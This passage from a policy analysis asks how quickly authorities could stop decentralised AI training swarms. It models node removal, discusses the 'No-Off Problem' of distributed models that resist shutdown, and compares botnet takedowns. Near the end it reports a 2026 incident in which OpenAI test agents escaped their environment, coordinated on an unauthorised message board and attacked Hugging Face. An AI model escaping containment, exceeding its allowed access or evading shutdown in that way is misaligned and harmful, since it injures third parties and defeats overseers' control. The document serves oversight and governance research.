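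A model divided among nodes is more fragile. Suppose that it has k stages with h holders each, and that an authority removes each node with probability r. A stage disappears if all its holders do, so the chance of losing at least one stage is

Q = 1 − (1 − rʰ)ᵏ

With 10 stages, 5 holders each and r = 0.5, Q is 27% if each node is removed independently. If the authority instead removes exactly 25 of the 50 nodes at random, Q is 24%. The table compares this arrangement with 50 nodes that each hold the whole model.

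| Chance of removing each node | Chance that no copy survives, if each node holds the whole model | Chance that at least one stage is lost, if each node holds one of 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 0% | 27% |
| 70% | Almost 0% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 61% | Almost 100% |

Splitting the model therefore makes a swarm much easier to destroy if nobody has saved a complete checkpoint. Even then, losing one stage might not end the project, because the operators would still have nine tenths of the layers and might be able to retrain the rest for less than the cost of a new run.

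Real seizures would often violate the independence assumption. If all 100 replicas were in one company's data centres, a single order might capture all or none of them, so a 99% chance of success would leave only a 1% chance that any survived. If one replica was in a country that refused to cooperate, it would survive even if the authority seized the other 99, so the location of the last few nodes can matter more than the average success rate.

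Some developers want to make complete copies impossible. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes networks in which each participant handles only part of the model and nobody can assemble the whole. The motive is commercial, since people will pay to use a shared model only if they cannot simply copy it. The paper measures protection by the ratio

E = (computation needed to obtain a working copy) / (computation needed to train the original)

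The numerator of E includes both the work an attacker does inside the network and any extra training afterwards. If E is at least 1, copying the model takes at least as much work as training it again. This design would help an authority that wanted to destroy the model, because organisers would find it harder to keep a spare copy. It would also prevent the authority from seizing a complete copy as evidence or for safety tests.

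The INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B teams did not try to prevent copying. They published intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models, so anybody could continue training from any of them. A secret swarm would not publish its checkpoints, but it could save them often. On INTELLECT-1, saving a checkpoint to disk took 60 seconds. Saving one after every exchange would add about 2% to the running time and limit the work lost in a takedown to less than an hour.

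An authority would need very good control of the chip market to prevent a restart by cutting off supply. A run like Covenant-72B, with twenty peers using eight B200s each, needs roughly the capacity of 360 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, so such a run needs about 1/44,000 of that capacity. A frontier run would need far more, which makes chip controls more useful against the largest swarms than against projects of this size.

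### The No-Off Problem

This difficulty is more serious if the model is dangerous while it runs. A few people can cut the power to a data centre. Long, who works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised networks, writes that a model on such a network keeps running as long as enough of the participating computers stay online to hold it. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of these networks.

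Payments would make participants reluctant to leave. A capable model could earn them money, and anyone who switched off a machine would lose that income while the others continued. People who had not yet joined would have to turn down the chance to earn if they stayed out. Long adds a more speculative danger, that a model able to influence people might persuade them to contribute more machines. The model would not need to be conscious or have aims of its own, since somebody could train it to recruit.

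Long concludes that such a model could be stopped only if all participants withdrew their machines within a short time. That is true if each machine holds a complete copy, but it overstates the difficulty if the model is divided into stages. In the example with 10 stages, the five holders of any one stage could stop the model by leaving together, unless somebody had saved a copy of their layers. They would still have to agree and leave before a newcomer downloaded their weights.

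As a last resort, Long suggests that outsiders might disrupt a dangerous run by repeatedly joining it and contributing bad updates. How well this worked would depend on how the network checked contributions. If it checked occasionally and took the deposits of participants caught cheating, an authority could accept the losses. If checks were nearly perfect and took little compute, the authority could not get bad updates accepted and might have to cut physical communications. Covenant-72B already scored updates and limited the influence of any single one, and such defenses against vandals also make this method less reliable for an authority.

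Long nevertheless argues that decentralised development would be safer overall than development by a few companies, for four reasons:

- Shared ownership would spread power more widely and give companies less reason to race.
- Smaller countries could help to build and govern large models instead of depending on foreign ones.
- Outsiders could examine the data and training methods for hidden or harmful behaviour.
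- If nobody could extract the weights, no individual could remove the model's safeguards without the agreement of others.

The transparency argument is the most convincing for existing networks, because both projects published far more about their training than leading companies usually do. But knowing how a model was trained does not reveal everything it will do. The safeguards argument does not apply to INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, whose weights anyone can download and alter. It also assumes that participants would vote against a dangerous change even if it were profitable. Long expects the race between companies to fade once pooled machines outperform any single company's, but Epoch AI's estimates make it unlikely that they will do so this decade.

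Kryś and colleagues are more worried about losing the ability to shut a model down, which they distinguish from the risk of publishing its weights. Most people who download a powerful model cannot afford to run it at scale, so they still depend on data centres, where an authority can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network could also supply the computing power, leaving no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene. They expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. People who build decentralised networks had recognised the problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

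For now, the public networks have central parts that an authority could shut down during training, but the finished model doesn't need them. A server with eight H100s has enough memory to run Covenant-72B, so anyone with such a server and a downloaded copy of the model can use it.

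## Botnet takedowns as a test of speed

No authority is known to have taken down a training swarm. Like a swarm, a botnet relies on many scattered machines, so botnet takedowns are the best available evidence of how quickly authorities could take down a swarm. Police disrupted each of the four botnets described here within days or weeks, but preparation took much longer, about two years in the best-documented case. At that pace, many training runs would finish before the police were ready. Three of the four later reappeared in some form.

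### Central and peer-to-peer control

Each hijacked computer in a botnet, called a bot, runs malicious software (malware) that lets one operator steal passwords, send spam or flood websites with traffic. The computers' owners usually don't know.

In a centrally controlled botnet, the bots report to a server and get their instructions from it. Krebs on Security (2014) points out that anyone who gains access to that server can disrupt the botnet or take it over. In one botnet, just 200 servers in the Netherlands controlled at least 17 million devices, according to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026). A security researcher had reported the network. According to Ars Technica's *Botnet of more than 17 million devices dismantled* (2026), the police seized several servers for investigation, and the hosting company took the botnet offline.

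In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no single server to seize. The security company CrowdStrike explains that bots in one such network, GameOver Zeus, also exchanged lists of neighbouring bots. If investigators can get the bots to accept a list that leads to the investigators' own servers, the bots stop contacting the operator. This is a form of sinkholing, or redirecting a botnet's traffic to a harmless destination. A training swarm whose nodes find each other through a shared address book might be open to the same approach.

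### Four takedowns

| | GameOver Zeus | Emotet | Qakbot | Sality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action began | Late May 2014 | 26 January 2021 | 25 August 2023 | 31 August 2026 |
| Control | Peer-to-peer | Three tiers of servers | Central servers | Peer-to-peer |
| Infected machines | 500,000 to 1 million | 1.6 million over ten months | Over 700,000 | Over 15,000, down from up to 1 million |
| Countries taking part | 12 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
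| Known preparation | 20 months from the first charges | 2 years | Not announced | Not announced |
| US legal action | Civil and criminal court orders | Repeated 14-day warrants | Search warrant | Domain seizures |
| Police removed the malware remotely | No | Yes, three months later | Yes | No |
| Return | July 2014 | November 2021 | December 2023 | Too early to judge |

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords, which criminals used to transfer money abroad. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* puts the losses at more than $100 million. A federal court in Pittsburgh allowed the FBI to redirect the bots to substitute servers when they requested instructions. The FBI could also record the bots' internet addresses and share them with companies and emergency response teams in other countries, so that they could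 help the owners of the infected computers. The FBI did not look at or delete anything on those computers.

Redirecting the bots was much faster than cleaning the infected computers. By July, all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But the number of infected computers had fallen by just 31%, even though their owners had good reason to want the malware removed.

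Emotet gave other criminals a way into computers, which they used to install malware of their own. It ran on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes three tiers. The first consisted mainly of hijacked web servers whose owners were unaware of it. The second passed messages on to the third, where the operators issued instructions. About every 15 minutes, each bot tried to contact the first-tier servers on its list. Police used this routine to take over the bots:

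1. Police outside the United States gained access to second- and third-tier servers in their own countries.
2. They replaced the Emotet malware on a server with a file of their own.
3. Bots downloaded the file as part of a normal Emotet update.
4. The file changed the bots' encryption keys and replaced their list of servers with a list of police servers.
5. The police servers recorded each bot's internet address and sent its messages no further.

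Delivery was slower than the 15-minute interval suggests. In the first 24 days, the file reached about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 computers in the United States that appeared to be infected, or under 5%. A computer had to be switched on and reach the right server to receive it. The FBI also counted infections by internet address, so it may have counted some computers more than once. The other computers were not necessarily still under the operators' control, because the police had also taken over the servers.

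In April 2021 a German police file uninstalled Emotet, but it did not remove malware that other criminals had installed through Emotet. Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021) reports that this cleaned all infected devices, but the file could only have worked on computers that had received it.

The FBI redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent the bots a command to download an uninstaller, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that tens of thousands of the more than 700,000 computers the FBI had identified had been cleaned by the day the takedown was announced.

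The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Courthouse News reports that Qakbot's administrators received $58 million in fees from ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023, so the seizure was equal to roughly 15% of that amount. Police can therefore sometimes seize money held on a blockchain, but taking a criminal group's savings is easier than stopping payments to every contributor in a training network.

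The operation against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been active since 2003, is a recent test. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes a sinkhole operation carried out by CrowdStrike, while authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against internet domains linked to the botnet. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find and help the victims.

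Botnet size estimates need careful reading, since those for Sality differ by a factor of over 700. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) gives over 15,000 infected machines. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) reports Europol's figures of up to one million at its peak and more than 11 million internet addresses over its lifetime. An authority that counted a swarm's nodes by internet address could overestimate the swarm's size in the same way.

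### Short actions after long investigations

Police began redirecting Qakbot's traffic on 25 August 2023 and announced the operation four days later. The Record reports that Latvian police took down servers on the first day, to coincide with action elsewhere. Coordinated action leaves operators little time to move to other servers, but it can't start until every country is ready.

Preparing a takedown takes far longer. DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that the Emotet takedown followed a two-year investigation in eight countries. The American part probably took longer. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, it began when a North Carolina school district, whose network Emotet had infected in 2017, contacted its local FBI office.

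The length of the GameOver Zeus investigation is less clear. The botnet appeared around September 2011. A year later, prosecutors charged someone known online as "Lucky12345", whom they eventually identified as Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged administrator. The takedown came 20 months after those charges, though some of the investigation concerned an earlier version of the malware.

Recent operations may be somewhat quicker. Aisuru, a botnet of devices such as routers and web cameras, emerged in late 2024 (Krebs on Security, 2026). Authorities disrupted it about a year and a half later, in March 2026, along with three related or similar botnets. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that the four had infected millions of devices. American investigators used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers, while Canada and Germany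 ran their own operations.

*Disrupting Glassworm*, CrowdStrike's account of its 2026 action against another botnet, argues that takedowns need not wait for "years of judicial process". It recommends attacking the technical services that criminals cannot easily replace. CrowdStrike sells security services and took part in the operation, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The Dutch case partly supports the conclusion, because a hosting company could disconnect the botnet's servers without arresting anyone or visiting any infected device.

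Investigators could probably prepare faster against an open training network than against a botnet. Much of the work on a botnet goes into understanding secret software and finding hidden servers. Covenant-72B's peers, by contrast, published the location of their updates. Investigators would not have this advantage against a secret swarm. Governments could shorten the preparation for either kind of network by agreeing in advance whom to contact, what evidence each country's courts require and who may order a takedown.

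### Legal authority to act on someone else's computer

In the Emotet case, foreign police had placed the file on a server abroad. The FBI applied for warrants as a precaution, in case a court regarded the operation as joint. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and by 22 February 2021 the FBI was applying for its fourth.

American judges can normally authorise searches only in their own districts, which would make a botnet case very slow. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure provides an exception. It lets one judge authorise a remote search of computers in many districts if:

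- the case concerns intentional damage to computers by means such as malware
- somebody has damaged the computers without authorisation
- the computers are in five or more districts.

"Damage" includes any impairment of a computer's data, programs or systems, so hijacked computers qualify. The Emotet warrant was still narrow. It let police record addresses and copy and replace the botnet's keys and server lists, but not read the owners' files or change how the rest of the computer worked.

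A swarm of hijacked computers would probably meet these conditions, since its operator would have installed the training software without permission. This exception would not apply to volunteers' computers, even if a new law made the training illegal, because volunteers install the software themselves and nobody has damaged their computers without authorisation. Congress would have to create a similar power for training offences, and other countries would need their own laws for machines on their territory.

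Today the volunteers may not be breaking any law. A court is unlikely to authorise police to remove lawful software from a computer whose owner wants to keep it. A cloud company could still suspend rented machines under its contract, and expiring licences could one day stop chips without any change to the owner's software.

### Owners who want help and owners who do not

Botnet victims want the same outcome as the police, so they install security updates, respond to warnings and do not try to reconnect to the criminals. Even so, cleaning their computers took months. Volunteers in a distributed training run could download the software again as soon as the organisers had a new coordinator. Removing it from their computers might therefore delay them by only a few hours, while seizing the coordinator would interrupt all of them at once.

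An authority that controlled the coordinator could send every node a warning that the run was illegal. Many volunteers might then leave, especially if they earned nothing from the run, but the effect is hard to predict. The warning would make no difference to contributors who knew the law and had joined anyway.

Controlling a swarm's coordinator would also help investigators identify its machines. Only computers infected with Emotet had the keys to communicate with its servers, so a successful connection was strong evidence of infection. A coordinator's records would similarly list the swarm's nodes with few false alarms, whereas the GPU classifier in the earlier example would flag about 3 million cards outside the swarm to find 989 that belonged to it. But the records would show internet addresses instead of names, and investigators would have to find the coordinator first.

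Hijacked devices would be poor training hardware. The four botnets in the March 2026 operation consisted mainly of devices such as video recorders, cameras and routers, which cannot train a large model. Ordinary computers are more useful, but few have powerful graphics cards. If 1% of Qakbot's 700,000 computers had a card that could do a tenth of an H100's work, and each ran for eight hours a day, together they would equal about 230 H100s. Ignoring losses from slow connections, they could complete the 10-billion-parameter run in a little over a week, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take more than three years. The computers' owners might also notice the noise, heat and higher electricity bills.

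### Whether a training run leaves enough time

A training run gives authorities more time than many botnet attacks. Help Net Security reports that most attacks flooding websites with traffic in 2025 lasted less than 10 minutes. A large training run needs expensive chips and steady power for weeks or months, and each day adds purchases, network traffic and electricity use that investigators can find.

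It would still leave too little time for an investigation as long as Emotet's. The table gives the share of a run that organisers would complete before a takedown, assuming that investigators learned of the run on its first day and the swarm worked at a constant speed. The runs are INTELLECT-1 (which lasted 42 days), a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, and the longest run that Rahman considers under MIRI's treaty.

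| Time needed to prepare and act | 42-day run | 290-day run | 740-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 30 days | 71% | 10% | 4% |
| 180 days | Finished | 62% | 24% |
| 2 years | Finished | Finished | 99% |

A response within a month would stop all three runs before they finished, although the shortest would be most of the way through. A takedown that took two years to prepare would be useless against the first two runs and nearly useless against the third. In practice, investigators would also lose the time before they detected the run.

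Attribution can take days even when one company runs all the machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were carrying out tasks, not training a model together, so the case is relevant only to the speed of detection and response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, the attack took place on 11–13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day, a week after the attack ended. It made the connection partly because it warned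 Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The delay came mainly from failing to recognise the problem, since OpenAI needed only about a day after the alert. Staff had traced an earlier alert, on 27 June, to the same kind of test but decided not to stop it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the dates of its response rest on the company's account.

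OpenAI could then shut down its own machines without permission from a court or another country. It reported that by 23 July it had stopped all work with the family of internal research models mainly responsible for the attack and locked down their weights. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from that family, which it had since found. Police dealing with a swarm would have to search for copies on computers they did not control.

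### Returning botnets and surviving checkpoints

A takedown often leaves the operators free to start again. Security researchers found a new variant of GameOver Zeus in July 2014, weeks after the takedown. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after police took over its servers. New Qakbot emails appeared in December 2023, less than four months after that botnet's takedown. Prosecutors had charged Bogachev, who was from Russia, in the GameOver Zeus case. Officials would not tell The Record whether the Qakbot operation had involved any arrests.

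Kelihos, another peer-to-peer botnet, was even more persistent. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* reports that it appeared in December 2010, three months after researchers neutralised its predecessor, Waledac. After each of several takeovers, the operators rebuilt the botnet in a more robust form. The fifth and last generation had about 40,000 infected machines when the Justice Department and CrowdStrike neutralised it in April 2017. Operators can therefore learn from repeated takedowns which parts of their system are weak.

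A takedown can be useful even if the botnet later returns. Most of a botnet's value is in its infected machines, so operators who lose access to them must infect new ones before they can earn as much again. This delay gives victims time, and police may also find evidence during the takedown. In the Emotet case, Dutch police found a database of stolen email addresses, usernames and passwords, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it.

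The value of a training run lies in its weights, so organisers with a recent checkpoint would lose much less. If police disconnected every node halfway through a 42-day run, organisers with a checkpoint and an equal number of new chips would need only another 21 days to finish. They would need the full 42 days if police also found every checkpoint.

Replacing the machines would be harder for a swarm than for a botnet. Botnet operators can spread malware cheaply by email, but the organisers of a large training run must buy, rent or borrow powerful chips. A chip registry could make a second purchase difficult, and volunteers might hesitate to join a network that police had just shut down. A takedown of a swarm would therefore work best if authorities seized the storage and the known checkpoints on the first day and then watched for new chip purchases.
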